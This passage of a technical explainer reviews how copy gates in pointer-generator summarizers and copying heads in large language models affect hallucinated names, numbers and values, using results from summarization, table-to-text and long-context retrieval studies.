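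None of these tests counted wrong names or numbers, and pointer dropout could make them more or less common. A better-trained generator is more likely to produce the right name when the gate opens by mistake. But with the pointer off, the loss for "Curry" is $-\log P_{\text{vocab}}(\text{Curry})$ even though the word is in the source, so the generator is also trained to produce restaurant names from the vocabulary.

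### Telling the gate when to copy

Developers can instead train the gate on explicit labels. For earlier summarizers trained this way, they labeled only certain words as copies, such as names or words missing from the vocabulary. Choi and colleagues label every word of the reference. Their first version, force-copy, labels a word "copy" whenever the source contains it and "generate" otherwise. Their second, force-copy-unk, labels a word "copy" only if it is also missing from the vocabulary.

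They also split the loss into three parts:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P_{\text{vocab}}(w^*) \;-\; \log A(w^*) \;+\; \text{gate loss}$$

Here $A(w^*)$ is the total attention on the reference word in the source, and the gate loss is $-\log(1-p_{\text{gen}})$ for a "copy" label and $-\log p_{\text{gen}}$ for a "generate" label. Under this loss each component has to do well by itself, whereas in the ordinary loss good copying can make up for a poor vocabulary prediction.

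Choi and colleagues tested this on models that write game reports from tables of basketball or baseball statistics. A separate program extracted facts from each report, such as a player's points, and checked them against the table. They also trained summarizers on news articles and measured how much weight the gate gave to copying:

| Training | Correct facts, basketball | Correct facts, baseball | Average weight on copying, news |
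|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 87.1% | 79.1% | 0.773 |
| Force-copy | 93.3% | 82.5% | 0.848 |
| Force-copy-unk | 95.4% | 84.5% | 0.018 |

The most accurate version, force-copy-unk, hardly uses its copy layer. All the numbers in the basketball tables are in the vocabulary, so the model learned to generate them, and the gate never gave copying more than half the weight for a number. Choi and colleagues attribute this version's accuracy to the attention part of the loss, which trains the model to look up the right number even when it then generates that number.

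The ranking reversed for news summaries. Human raters compared summaries of 50 articles and mostly saw no difference in factual accuracy. They preferred force-copy in 16.0% of its comparisons with the ordinary model and the ordinary model in 4.7%. Against force-copy-unk, they preferred the ordinary model by 20.7% to 11.3%. Choi and colleagues point out that a model can copy only names and figures from a table, but almost any word from an article. A summarizer that copies most of its words has fewer chances to change the facts.

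Training with labels of this kind still rewards the model for inventing values. If the reference contains "18:00" and the source doesn't, the label is "generate". The source has no matching word to attend to, so the rest of the loss is $-\log p_{\text{gen}} - \log P_{\text{vocab}}(\text{18:00})$, as in the ordinary pointer-generator. To stop rewarding invention, developers would have to correct the reference or leave that word out of the loss.

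## How often do summaries and descriptions written with copy layers contain hallucinated values?

In the first assessment of the pointer-generator, See and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it almost always copied factual details correctly and that there were "no fabrications". They based this on sample summaries and did not count errors. One of those samples, the Nigerian summary, contains a misplaced detail. The scores they computed measure overlap with a reference summary, so a wrong date lowers them no more than any other word that fails to match.

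Their final model also copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the people who wrote the reference summaries. A sentence copied whole can't contain a hallucinated value, so these summaries were a fairly easy test for hallucination.

### The same model with and without copying

The most direct evidence that copying reduces wrong values comes from restaurant descriptions. Shimorina and Gardent (2018), in *Handling Rare Items in Data-to-Text Generation*, trained an encoder-decoder with attention, both with and without the pointer-generator's copy layer and coverage. Each model turned a record of three to eight slots, such as a pub's name, its customer rating and a nearby landmark, into a short recommendation.

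The usual split of this data keeps whole records apart, but the same restaurant name can appear in both training and testing. Shimorina and Gardent also made a stricter split, in which four names appear only in the test set. One judge then checked the texts for 40 records, slot by slot. The table gives errors as a percentage of the slots in the records:

| Error | Plain model | With copying | With placeholders |
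|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value, usual split | 16.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Added detail, usual split | 6.5% | 0% | 5.4% |
| Wrong value, four names held out | 28.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| Added detail, four names held out | 0% | 4.8% | 2.2% |

In the usual data split, copying removed every wrong value and every added detail. With unfamiliar restaurant names, it removed fewer than half of the wrong values, and the copying model added details while the plain model added none. Each record has several slots but only one restaurant name, so an error rate of 16% across all slots could mean that most of the names were wrong. These results are disappointing because copying is meant to reproduce words the model has never seen. They are consistent with the random-string experiments on dialogue trackers, where models trained on familiar values often failed on new ones.

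The last column shows an older method called delexicalization. A program replaces each name in the record with a placeholder, the model writes "NAME is a coffee shop", and the program puts the name back. The model never handles the name, so it can't substitute a different one. Preparing the training texts is difficult because the program has to match phrases such as "the former President of the United States" to "Barack Obama" in the record.

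With a sample of only 40, the test would find no wrong values about one time in eight even if 5% of the copying model's texts contained one. Coverage may also account for some of the gain. An automatic check of the full test sets, which counted wrong, missing and extra values together, gave less extreme results. Copying cut the error rate from 26.1% to 7.3% in the usual split and from 29.6% to 17.1% in the stricter one.

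For summaries, Maynez and colleagues provide a looser comparison, because their systems differ in more than copying. They took 500 articles from XSum, the collection of one-sentence BBC summaries, and had three trained annotators mark the words in each summary that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one word in common. The table separates information added from outside the article from information that the summary took from the article but misrepresented:

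| Writer of the summary | Copy layer | Added | Misrepresented | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | Yes | 63.3% | 19.9% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | No | 71.5% | 17.7% | 78.5% |
| Transformer without pretraining | No | 68.1% | 19.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer pretrained as BERT | No | 64.1% | 16.9% | 73.1% |
| BBC journalists | – | 73.1% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The pointer-generator added information least often, but of the other systems, only the convolutional network differed from it by a statistically significant amount. It misrepresented the article slightly more often than the others, though this could be due to chance. Copying therefore reduced additions a little but did not reduce misrepresentation, and a pretrained model without a copy layer did about as well.

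These figures cover any unsupported wording, including verbs, so they overstate the rate of hallucinated values. But many of the errors involve names. For the article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for London mayor, the pointer-generator produced a summary saying that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected. The article contains the surname but not "Nigel", so the model combined a word from its vocabulary with one it could copy.

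### Why the rate is 8% on one news collection and 75% on another

The pointer-generator did far better on CNN/Daily Mail, the collection that See and colleagues used. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, had nine crowd workers judge each sentence of 100 summaries against the article. They counted a summary as incorrect if it had at least one incorrect sentence, and found errors in 8% of the pointer-generator's summaries. With 100 summaries, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%. In a separate trial on 50 summaries, the combined verdict of nine workers agreed well with expert labels.

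Two newer systems made errors in 25% and 26% of their summaries. Both can also copy, so having a copy layer doesn't explain why they made more errors than the pointer-generator. Falke and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer systems' freer rewording. Those systems also had better ROUGE scores, so a developer choosing by ROUGE would have picked a less accurate system.

Most of the errors that Falke and colleagues describe are misassignments. In one pointer-generator summary, "prince george is due to give birth to her second child", although the article says this of the duchess. In another, Jim Jepps's blog is attributed to the politician Natalie Bennett. The rate of hallucinated values in this sample is therefore probably well below 8%.

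The two studies used different instructions and counting rules, which could explain why one found 8% and the other 75%, but *FEQA* (2020) found the same pattern using a single procedure for both collections. The pointer-generator made errors in more than half of its sentences when trained on XSum, and models trained on CNN/Daily Mail were significantly more faithful. Contradictions of the article were more common with CNN/Daily Mail, while hallucinations were more common with XSum.

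The main reason is that XSum uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the summary and the rest of the article as the source. An opening sentence often gives a full name, an age or a place that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so 76.9% of the reference summaries contain something unsupported, though most of it is presumably true. A model trained on these references learns to supply such details whether or not the source contains them. The pointer-generator's rate is almost the same, at 75.3%, but it generates these details without the journalists' knowledge of the facts.

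Copying is also less useful when the reference summary rewords everything. Wilber and colleagues point out that the pointer-generator beat a plain model by about nine ROUGE-1 points on CNN/Daily Mail but by only one on XSum.

Another early figure, that nearly 30% of machine summaries are false, does not apply to copying models. It comes from *Faithful to the Original*, in which Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) found 27 false summaries among 100 that a plain encoder-decoder had written for single news sentences. They left out the copy layer and suggested adding one later. Their data also had every digit replaced by "#" and every rare word by "UNK", so the count could not include wrong numbers and would miss many wrong names. Most of the errors they found were verbs with the wrong subject or object. When they also gave the model a list of facts extracted from the sentence, the number of false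 summaries fell to 6.

### When the gate opens

The gate mostly copies on CNN/Daily Mail and mostly generates on XSum, but on both it varies from word to word. To examine why, Wilber and colleagues measured how uncertain the vocabulary distribution and the copy distribution were at each step. Their measure was entropy, which is low when one word has nearly all the probability and high when many words share it.

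The gate value $p_{\text{gen}}$ tended to be higher, favoring generation over copying, when the vocabulary distribution had lower entropy. The correlation was −0.47 on CNN/Daily Mail and −0.55 on XSum. $p_{\text{gen}}$ also tended to be higher when there was more uncertainty about what to copy, with a weak correlation on CNN/Daily Mail (0.12) and a stronger one on XSum (0.54).

This rule is sensible for grammar but risky for values, because a generator can be certain of a word that is common in the training text even if the article doesn't support it. "Nigel" is a likely example, since the real leader of UKIP at the time was Nigel Farage. After "UKIP leader", the vocabulary distribution probably put a lot of weight on "Nigel", and the gate tends to open when that happens.

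Wilber and colleagues found that the type of word explains 59% of the variation in $p_{\text{gen}}$ on CNN/Daily Mail, more than any other factor they measured. The model leans towards copying for names and numbers. A $p_{\text{gen}}$ near 1 almost never puts a value at risk here, because 92% of the steps with $p_{\text{gen}}$ above 0.95 produce sentence-ending punctuation.

On XSum, the type of word explains only 23% of the variation. The gate still shifts towards copying for proper nouns and at the start of quotations. In a story about a rollercoaster accident, for example, it closed for the ride's name, "Smiler". But the gate's average value is so high that even when it shifts towards copying, it often leaves substantial weight on the vocabulary.

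### Basketball reports checked against the table

News summaries are hard to check automatically because an article can express the same fact in many ways. Descriptions written from a table of statistics are easier to check. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) pairs professionally written reports of basketball games, about 337 words long on average, with the statistics of each game. A model receives 628 records, such as "Russell Westbrook, points, 50", and writes the report.

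A string search would be almost useless here, since most small numbers occur somewhere among 628 records. The measure that Wiseman and colleagues introduced, relation generation, checks whole facts instead. A program finds every name and number that share a sentence, and a classifier decides what the number means for that name, such as points or rebounds, or that the two are unrelated. The program then looks up each fact in the table:

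$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\text{extracted facts that the table contains}|}{|\text{all extracted facts}|}$$

If a report credits a teammate with Westbrook's 50 points, the fact counts as wrong even though 50 is in the table. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish misassigned values from hallucinated ones.

Wiseman and colleagues compared two kinds of copy layer. The joint version uses one softmax for both generating and copying, as CopyNet does. The conditional version has a separate gate, so copy probabilities are normalized over the table's values alone. The conditional version also had some extra guidance in training about which record to copy from. When a number in the reference report matched several records, the loss favoured those whose player or team appeared in the same sentence.

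The table shows results on the development set. "Reconstruction" is an extra training task in which the model has to recover table records from the decoder's internal states.

| Writer of the report | Precision | Correct facts per report |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 99.4% | 49.7 |
| Journalists | 91.8% | 12.8 |
| Joint copying | 47.0% | 10.7 |
| Joint copying with reconstruction | 62.1% | 10.9 |
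| Conditional copying | 71.1% | 12.6 |

These figures imply about five wrong facts per report for conditional copying and twelve for joint copying, so a model with a copy layer can still have a very high error rate when the source has hundreds of similar values. One report from the best model gave both teams a record of 38 wins and 26 losses and said "the Rockets" out-rebounded "the Rockets" 49 to 49. The comparison doesn't measure how much copying helped, because it includes no model without a copy layer.

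The journalists' score of 91.8% suggests that up to 8% of the facts in the reference reports have no support in the table. Some of these are probably the classifier's mistakes, since it was right only a little over 90% of the time on unseen data. Reports in a second collection, written by fans, often covered things that weren't in the statistics. Every model did so badly on that collection that Wiseman and colleagues set it aside.

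They also asked crowd workers to count the supported and contradicted facts in sentences from 20 games. Of the facts from conditional copying, 67% were supported, compared with 42% from joint copying and 74% from journalists (calculated from the averages per sentence). The workers agreed with the automatic measure about which copy layer was better. But they presumably made many mistakes, because a quarter of the journalists' facts are unlikely to have contradicted the table.

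Later systems improved a lot. Choi and colleagues' best basketball model, from 2021, reached about 95%. Small gaps are unreliable because the fact-extracting programs differ, but a rise from 71% to 95% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

### Leaving out what the table doesn't support

WikiBio pairs the fact boxes of 728,321 Wikipedia biographies with the first sentence of each article. In 62% of the examples, the sentence contains something that the box does not. *Sticking to the Facts* (Tian, Narayan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Frank Lino, whose box lists a birth date, a birthplace and a photo caption that mentions FBI surveillance. The article's first sentence calls him a member of a crime family, but a pointer-generator called him "an American criminal defense attorney".

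Throwing out every flawed example would discard most of the data, so Tian and colleagues tried to train the model only on the supported parts of each sentence. Their method, confident decoding, gives each word a confidence score:

$$C = A + (1-A)\,P_B$$

$A$ measures how much the model draws on the source when it generates the word, and rises towards 1 as the gate moves towards copying. $P_B$ is the probability of the word under a second language model, which learns the standard phrasing of biographies and receives little information from the source. So a word can score high either because it comes from the table or because it is standard phrasing.

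For example, suppose $A$ is 0.9 for "Lino" and 0.3 for both "born" and "attorney", while $P_B$ is 0.01 for "Lino", 0.9 for "born" and 0.05 for "attorney". The confidence scores are then 0.90, 0.93 and 0.34. "Attorney" gets a low score because it carries information the model did not take from the source.

During training, the method keeps or skips each reference word at random, with a probability of keeping it that rises with its confidence:

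$$P(\text{keep}) = \frac{C^{\rho}}{C^{\rho}+\gamma}$$

The model learns both $\rho$ and $\gamma$. On WikiBio, $\rho$ settled at about 3.4, which makes the odds of keeping "born" about 32 times the odds of keeping "attorney". When training skips a word like "attorney", it no longer rewards the model for inventing a profession. When the trained model generates text, a further adjustment shifts probability towards high-confidence words.

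Human raters judged 500 sentences from each model and called a sentence faithful only if all its information was supported. The method raised the pointer-generator's share of faithful sentences from 79.6% to 86.8%, which cut the unfaithful share by about a third. Even without the method, the pointer-generator was more faithful than three other models that also lacked it, including one whose encoder and decoder were both initialized from BERT, which reached 75.0%. These rates are somewhat generous because raters also accepted information that was in the reference but not in the table.

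The improved sentences were about two words shorter and conveyed slightly less of the table, with the coverage score falling from 39.4% to 37.8%. The new sentence about Lino ends "is an American", which is faithful but not very informative. In tests that removed one component at a time, skipping unsupported words accounted for about two thirds of the gain on an automatic precision score, so the training references were evidently a large part of the problem.

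### Summarizers after the copy layer

By the early 2020s, the leading summarizers were pretrained models such as BART and PEGASUS, which have no separate copy layer. *CLIFF* (2021) reports that on XSum, 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's still contained at least one error that introduced information not in the article. This count excludes additions that Wikipedia confirms, so it uses a narrower definition of error than the 64.1% that Maynez and colleagues reported for a BERT-based model. BART's lower figure may therefore reflect the definition more than the model.

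*CLIFF* also found that the models tended to give a lower probability to the first token of a name or number that was part of such an error. True additions from world knowledge often had a higher probability, so this probability may help to tell the two apart. However, annotators agreed only moderately on what was an error.

Marfurt and Henderson (2022), in *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, adapted existing error labels for 250 BART summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles and found a hallucinated word in 9.2% of them. This is too close to the pointer-generator's 8% to tell which model hallucinates less often, especially as the studies counted errors differently. Across the BART summaries, 57 of about 15,700 words were hallucinated. Of those, 26 (roughly one in 600 of all words) brought in information from outside the article, and the other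 31 combined the article's own information wrongly.

BART's low hallucination rate depends on how much it copies. Marfurt and Henderson also selected 150 sentences that used many words not found in the article or drew on many separate parts of it. Of these, 52% contained a hallucination, compared with 3.5% in the ordinary sample, and five out of six hallucinated words added information from outside the article.

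## How do large language models copy, and does adding a copy gate help them?

Most current large language models have no separate copy layer. They copy with the same parts they use for everything else, so no number like $p_{\text{gen}}$ divides each step between copying and generating.

A large language model keeps a running vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has 36 layers. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the vector. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately and adds its result. Researchers think these networks hold much of the model's knowledge. After the last layer, a single output layer scores every token in the vocabulary against the running vector.

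To copy "Curry" from the booking request, the heads must add enough information about the word to the running vector for the output layer to pick it from a vocabulary that often has more than 100,000 entries. The same indirect route made the early generators confuse Tunisia with Norway, though modern models are much better at copying this way.

### Heads that copy

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a pair of heads that continues a sequence the model has seen before. Suppose the model has just written "Curry":

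1. In an earlier layer, one head has copied information about each token into the token after it. The first "Garden" in the request therefore carries a trace of "Curry".
2. In a later layer, a second head, the induction head, looks for a token with a trace of "Curry" and finds that "Garden".
3. The induction head raises the score of "Garden" as the next token.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the process takes two layers because the model's representation of "Garden" at first contains no information about the word before it. The process works for any pair of tokens, even random ones. Few heads specialize in it. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B scored at least 0.3 for this kind of matching, on a scale from 0 to 1.

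An induction head that matches only one token, here "Garden", can make the same mistake as the pointer-generator and produce "Curry Garden House". A head that matches several recent tokens would avoid this mistake, and the definition Olsson and colleagues use allows such heads.

Other heads copy meanings. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the whole word as a concept. When the researchers disabled the 32 strongest token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and asked it to repeat a sentence, the model paraphrased it, changing "My comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropping a phrase. The model could still copy lists of English words but not lists of random tokens. A booking reference such as "X7QK2" has no meaning for the concept-copying heads to copy, so reproducing it presumably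 depends on the token-copying heads alone.

### What happens when the copying heads fail

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that fetch a requested fact from a long text. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. As the model wrote each token of the answer, they checked whether a head's highest attention was on that same token in the needle:

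$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|\text{needle tokens the head copied}|}{|\text{needle tokens}|}$$

Only about 3% to 6% of attention heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. In one test, the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. When the retrieval heads were masked, the model's output named the Golden Gate Bridge instead. Masking the same number of random heads had much less effect.

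The errors match known errors of copy layers. With only the strongest heads masked, models returned part of the needle, such as the sandwich without the park. As more heads were masked, the models invented answers more often. Even with nothing masked, the models sometimes extracted the wrong passage because the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong place.

When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads attended mainly to the first token of the input, which carries little information. A head that finds no match must still attend to something, and attending to the first token is harmless. But nothing stops the rest of the model from supplying an answer.

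The set of copying heads also changes from token to token. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, counted about 20 active retrieval heads per step in Qwen3-8B, but 415 of its 1,152 heads were active at least once. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% as they masked up to 20 of the heads active at each step. A large drop is unsurprising because the masked heads were chosen for attending to the right token. Other strong retrieval heads became active in their place but did not restore the correct answer, which is more informative than the drop itself.

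### Which layers extract a name

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) located the layers in Qwen3-8B that do this copying. The study used short prompts that state a person's name and then ask for it, built from 100 famous names and five templates.

Their first method, "genie-in-a-bottle", lets the name reach the answer only through a chosen window of layers. It takes three runs:

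1. Run the prompt up to the start of the window and save the vector at the name's position.
2. Insert that vector and let only the layers inside the window attend to it. Save the resulting vector at the position where the answer will begin.
3. Insert this second vector into a fresh run in which another word has replaced the name, and let the model finish its answer.

Windows in the first half of the model never recovered the name. In the second half, recovery was nearly complete for the best windows of 12 layers. Most of the recovery came from two groups of layers, one around layer 20 and one near the end, while the layers around 24 contributed little. These figures exclude prompts on which the setup itself made the model give a wrong name, and another name for the same person counts as correct.

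The second method, "attention lobotomy", zeroes the attention from chosen tokens to other tokens and leaves all other weights unchanged. Blocking attention to the name in the same two groups of layers caused the most failures, so these layers are necessary as well as sufficient.

He and colleagues stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, while the position that writes the answer could still attend to it. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different name for the right person, such as "George" for "Orwell". When a prompt listed "apple, mouse, Nobel, and flute" and asked for the person, it answered "Mouse". The same intervention therefore produced both a hallucinated value ("George", which is not in the source) and a misassigned one ("Mouse", which is in the source but is the wrong item).

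The surrounding words mostly don't store the name. When the answer position could attend to these words but not to the name, nearly all answers were wrong. The surrounding words seem to guide later attention towards the name, and letting them attend to the name in just two layers restored much of the accuracy. Copying a value therefore depends on how the model processes the surrounding text, as well as on finding the right token.

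The study tests one fairly small model on very short prompts. The names in the prompts are also famous, and a model can write "George" in place of "Orwell" only because it has stored the connection between them. It would have no stored connection for an unknown restaurant's name, so its errors might look different.

### How stored knowledge competes with the source

The pointer-generator keeps its two distributions separate until the gate mixes them. In a language model, information from the source and from stored knowledge mixes earlier, in the running vector $h$. Ignoring a rescaling step and the overlap between the two, the score of a token $v$ with output vector $w_v$ is

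$$w_v^\top h = w_v^\top h_{\text{source}} + w_v^\top h_{\text{stored}}$$

Suppose that, for the source that dates the founding of Google to 2001, each year is one token, the copying heads add 4 to the score of "2001", and stored knowledge adds 5 to the score of "1998", with all other scores negligible. The softmax then gives "1998" a probability of 73%, even though the heads have found the right place in the source. A pointer-generator with 80% of the weight on copying could give "1998" at most 20%, a limit that a plain language model lacks.

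Experiments with masked heads support the idea of two routes. Wu and colleagues found that masking Mistral-7B's retrieval heads made little difference when the model answered directly, presumably relying on stored knowledge, but seriously impaired its performance when it had to write out its reasoning and refer back to the question.

Strong models can also answer from stored knowledge when the source contradicts it. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored only 47.5% on a part of the FaithEval test in which the source contradicts common knowledge. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

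### What a restored gate could improve

Several teams have tried to add something like a copy gate back into language models. Some of their tests measure how much of the source a model reproduces when it should copy, while others measure how often it stays faithful to the source when its stored knowledge disagrees. Improvement on either measure doesn't guarantee fewer hallucinated values, because a model can also invent a value when the source has none to copy.

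Let $m$ be the share of slots for which the source gives no value, $a$ the rate at which the model invents values for them, and $b$ the rate at which it invents values for the remaining slots. The overall rate is

$$m\,a + (1-m)\,b$$

About 80% of the slots in MultiWOZ are empty at a typical turn. If $a$ is 0.5% and $b$ is 1%, the model invents a value for 0.6% of all slots. Perfect copying would reduce $b$ to zero, but the overall rate would still be 0.4%. Nearly all tests of restored gates use sources that contain an answer, so at best they measure $b$.

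### Gates for a finished model

The least resource-intensive approach changes how the model picks the next token but leaves its weights unchanged. *DeCoRe* (2024), for example, runs a second copy of the model with its retrieval heads masked and penalizes the tokens to which this copy assigns high probability.

Sun, Si and colleagues (2024), in *LargePiG*, instead built a pointer-generator out of parts that a language model already has. The copy distribution $A(w)$ comes from the model's own attention to the source, averaged over heads and rescaled to add up to 1. The gate comes from an observation about layers. If the output layer reads the running vector a few layers early, its predictions for words like "of" are usually close to final, while its predictions for names and dates still change. LargePiG measures this change as a distance $d$ between the final distribution $q_N$ and the distribution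 $q_j$ from each of several late layers:

$$p_{\text{copy}} = \text{average of } d(q_N, q_j)$$

A developer can use the largest or smallest distance instead of the average to make the model copy more or less. LargePiG then mixes copying and generating as the pointer-generator does, with $p_{\text{copy}}$ as the weight on copying.

Sun and colleagues tested LargePiG on search queries for videos and documents, counting how often a model gave the best query a higher probability than every flawed one. LargePiG raised this rate for Qwen1.5 7B from 40.4% to 41.5% on videos and from 27.3% to 29.9% on documents. On FACTOR, which tests whether a model gives true continuations of a passage a higher probability than false ones, LLaMA-7B improved from 58.3% to 71.0% on news but only from 58.6% to 60.4% on Wikipedia text, where stored knowledge is more useful. Decoding took at most 6% longer in tests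 with Llama 2.

These tests score ready-made texts, so they don't measure how often the model invents a value in its own writing. The gate also has a weakness when used for extraction, because it responds to signs that a fact is coming whether or not the source contains that fact. If the request contains no booking time, $p_{\text{copy}}$ could still be high, and the copy distribution would have to spread over other words, such as "four".

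Tong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HAVE*, add evidence from the source to the model's distribution without taking anything away. Their method gives more weight to heads that attend strongly to varied parts of the context. It then multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head would pass on, because a head can attend to a token and still take little from it. Adding up the results by word gives the evidence $U(w)$, and the final score is

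$$S(w) = P(w) + \alpha\, H(P)\, U(w)$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of the model's distribution, scaled between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, so the evidence counts most when the model is uncertain. Only tokens that already rank among the model's top candidates can gain.

Tong and colleagues tested this with three models on five question-answering collections, and it beat ordinary greedy decoding in 14 of the 15 combinations. On NQ-Swap, whose altered sources conflict with stored knowledge, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 68.0% to 70.4% for Llama 2 7B and from 66.9% to 72.8% for Mistral 7B. The two new components account for only part of such gains. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several pieces of evidence, Llama 2 7B rose from 53.3% to 55.7% with the components and to 54.9% without them.

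HAVE can do little to correct a confident error. Suppose the model gives "1998" a probability of 0.9 and "2001" a probability of 0.1. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, $H(P)$ is only 0.03, so $\alpha$ would have to exceed 25 for "2001" to overtake "1998", even if all the evidence supported it. The method also never lowers the score of a token that is absent from the source. If "18:00" is the model's confident guess for the missing booking time, it will probably stay in the output.

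### Training a model to quote

Long and colleagues made no change to the output layer and instead trained models to quote. They started from a correlation in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with marked hallucinations. Among six models that answered the same 839 questions, those that copied more from the source tended to hallucinate less. They measured copying in an answer $A$ by its copied fragments $f$:

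$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_f |f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_f |f|^2$$

Density detects stitched values that coverage and a word-by-word search both miss. "Curry Garden" is one two-word fragment and scores 2, while "Curry House" is two one-word fragments and scores 1.

The training examples for CopyPasteLLM came from models prompted to answer in several ways. Some prompts required the model to select whole sentences from the source and put them in order. Another had the model revise its answer until it copied enough. The best of these answers were then paired with less faithful ones, and models were trained to prefer the copying answer. This training needed only 365 questions, compared with 18,000 for the strongest earlier method.

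The table gives accuracy on the part of FaithEval where the source contradicts common knowledge:

| Model | Best earlier method | CopyPasteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.1% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1% | 92.6% |

This comparison favours CopyPasteLLM, because 241 of its 365 training questions came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues removed those questions from the test, but the remaining ones were still the same kind of problem. ConFiQA, another collection with false sources, is a fairer test. On its simplest questions, CopyPasteLLM with Llama-3-8B scored 83.6%, compared with 74.4% for the best other method not trained on ConFiQA. Where the sources were true, average accuracy across three models and four sets of questions rose from 90.3% to 95.7%, so following false sources more often did not reduce accuracy with true ones.

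To find out what training had changed, Long and colleagues ran the models with and without the source. The vectors for words taken from the source looked much the same before and after training, while those for words the models preferred without the source had moved. They conclude that training weakened the influence of stored knowledge and did not improve reading of the source. In the example with the two years, this would mean lowering the 5 for "1998", not raising the 4 for "2001". Their main evidence is a two-dimensional projection of the vectors, which can distort distances, so the explanation is plausible but not settled.

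If it is right, the same training might make the model less likely to write "18:00" when the user gives no time, since that guess comes from stored knowledge. But it might also teach the model to quote something whenever it is asked a question. The published tests measure whether answers follow the source but don't include empty slots.

### A gate built in from the start

Godey and Artzi trained models with a copy gate from scratch. Their Copy-Paste Language Models have 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Next to the ordinary output layer, they have a copy layer that can point to any earlier token. The vocabulary has one extra entry, a copy token that never appears in the text, and its probability $c$ is the gate. The copy layer has an extra entry too, the sink, with probability $s$. Sampling the next token works like this:

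1. Draw from the vocabulary, including the copy token. If the result is an ordinary token, write it.
2. If the result is the copy token, draw from the earlier positions and the sink. If the result is a position, write the token that stands there.
3. If the result is the sink, go back to the vocabulary, now without the copy token, and write a token from it.

The model copies only if it draws the copy token and then does not draw the sink. The effective gate is therefore

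$$\lambda = c\,(1-s)$$

The final mixture has the same form as the pointer-generator's, with $1-\lambda$ in place of $p_{\text{gen}}$. The model learns when to copy through ordinary next-token prediction, without copy labels.

The model needs the sink because it sets the gate $c$ before the copy layer searches for anything to copy. Suppose $c$ is 0.8 but the request has no booking time, the vocabulary distribution gives "18:00" a probability of 0.8, and "four" gets 0.3 of the copy distribution. Without a sink, "18:00" scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and "four" scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so the model copies the party size into the time slot. If the sink takes 0.9, $\lambda$ falls to 0.08, so "four" gets 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.024 from copying and "18:00" gets 0.92 × 0.8 = 0.736.

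So the sink keeps the model from outputting a misassigned value but still allows a hallucinated one. This suits general text, where the next word often has to be new. In extraction, it lets the model generate a value from the vocabulary when the source has none to copy. The sink would help if the developers had trained the model to answer "none" in such cases, since "none" could then score highest in the vocabulary.

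On average, the gate only loosely limits words from outside the context. In a 135-million-parameter model, $c$ averaged 0.21 and $s$ averaged 0.57, so 9% of the weight went to copying. The copy layer can also point to the model's own output. Once the model has written "18:00", it can copy that time later, and a high copy weight would then not show that the source supports it.

The sink mainly helped models with short attention windows. Godey and Artzi tested sliding-window models, whose layers attend only to the most recent tokens. The sink lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by about 0.3 with a window of 32 tokens, but made no difference with windows of 512 tokens or more.

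### Better retrieval, but no count of invented values

Sliding-window models also gained most from the copy layer as a whole, which can access tokens that the other layers no longer can. In one test, Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in 1,000 to 64,000 tokens of filler and asked for it. Without the copy layer, a model with a 256-token window found the number 14.3% of the time, mostly when it was near the end. With the copy layer, the model found it 99.4% of the time.

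The table compares this with two harder tasks from RULER, a set of long-text tests, at a length of 4,000 tokens. In these "multi-key" tasks, the model has to find one of several similar items. Each cell gives the percent accuracy of models with 1.7 billion parameters, first without the copy layer and then with it.

| Attention in the layers | Hidden number | Multi-key, first task | Multi-key, second task |
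|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 49.7, 54.8 | 62, 67 | 6, 4 |
| Mixed | 58.2, 83.6 | 62, 90 | 6, 8 |
| Sliding window | 14.3, 99.4 | 8, 39 | 3, 3 |

The multi-key tasks are closer to a request that names both the Curry Garden and the Garden House. The copy layer helps with the first task but does almost nothing for the second, where all the models fail. Access to every token is evidently not enough for a model to pick the right one to copy.

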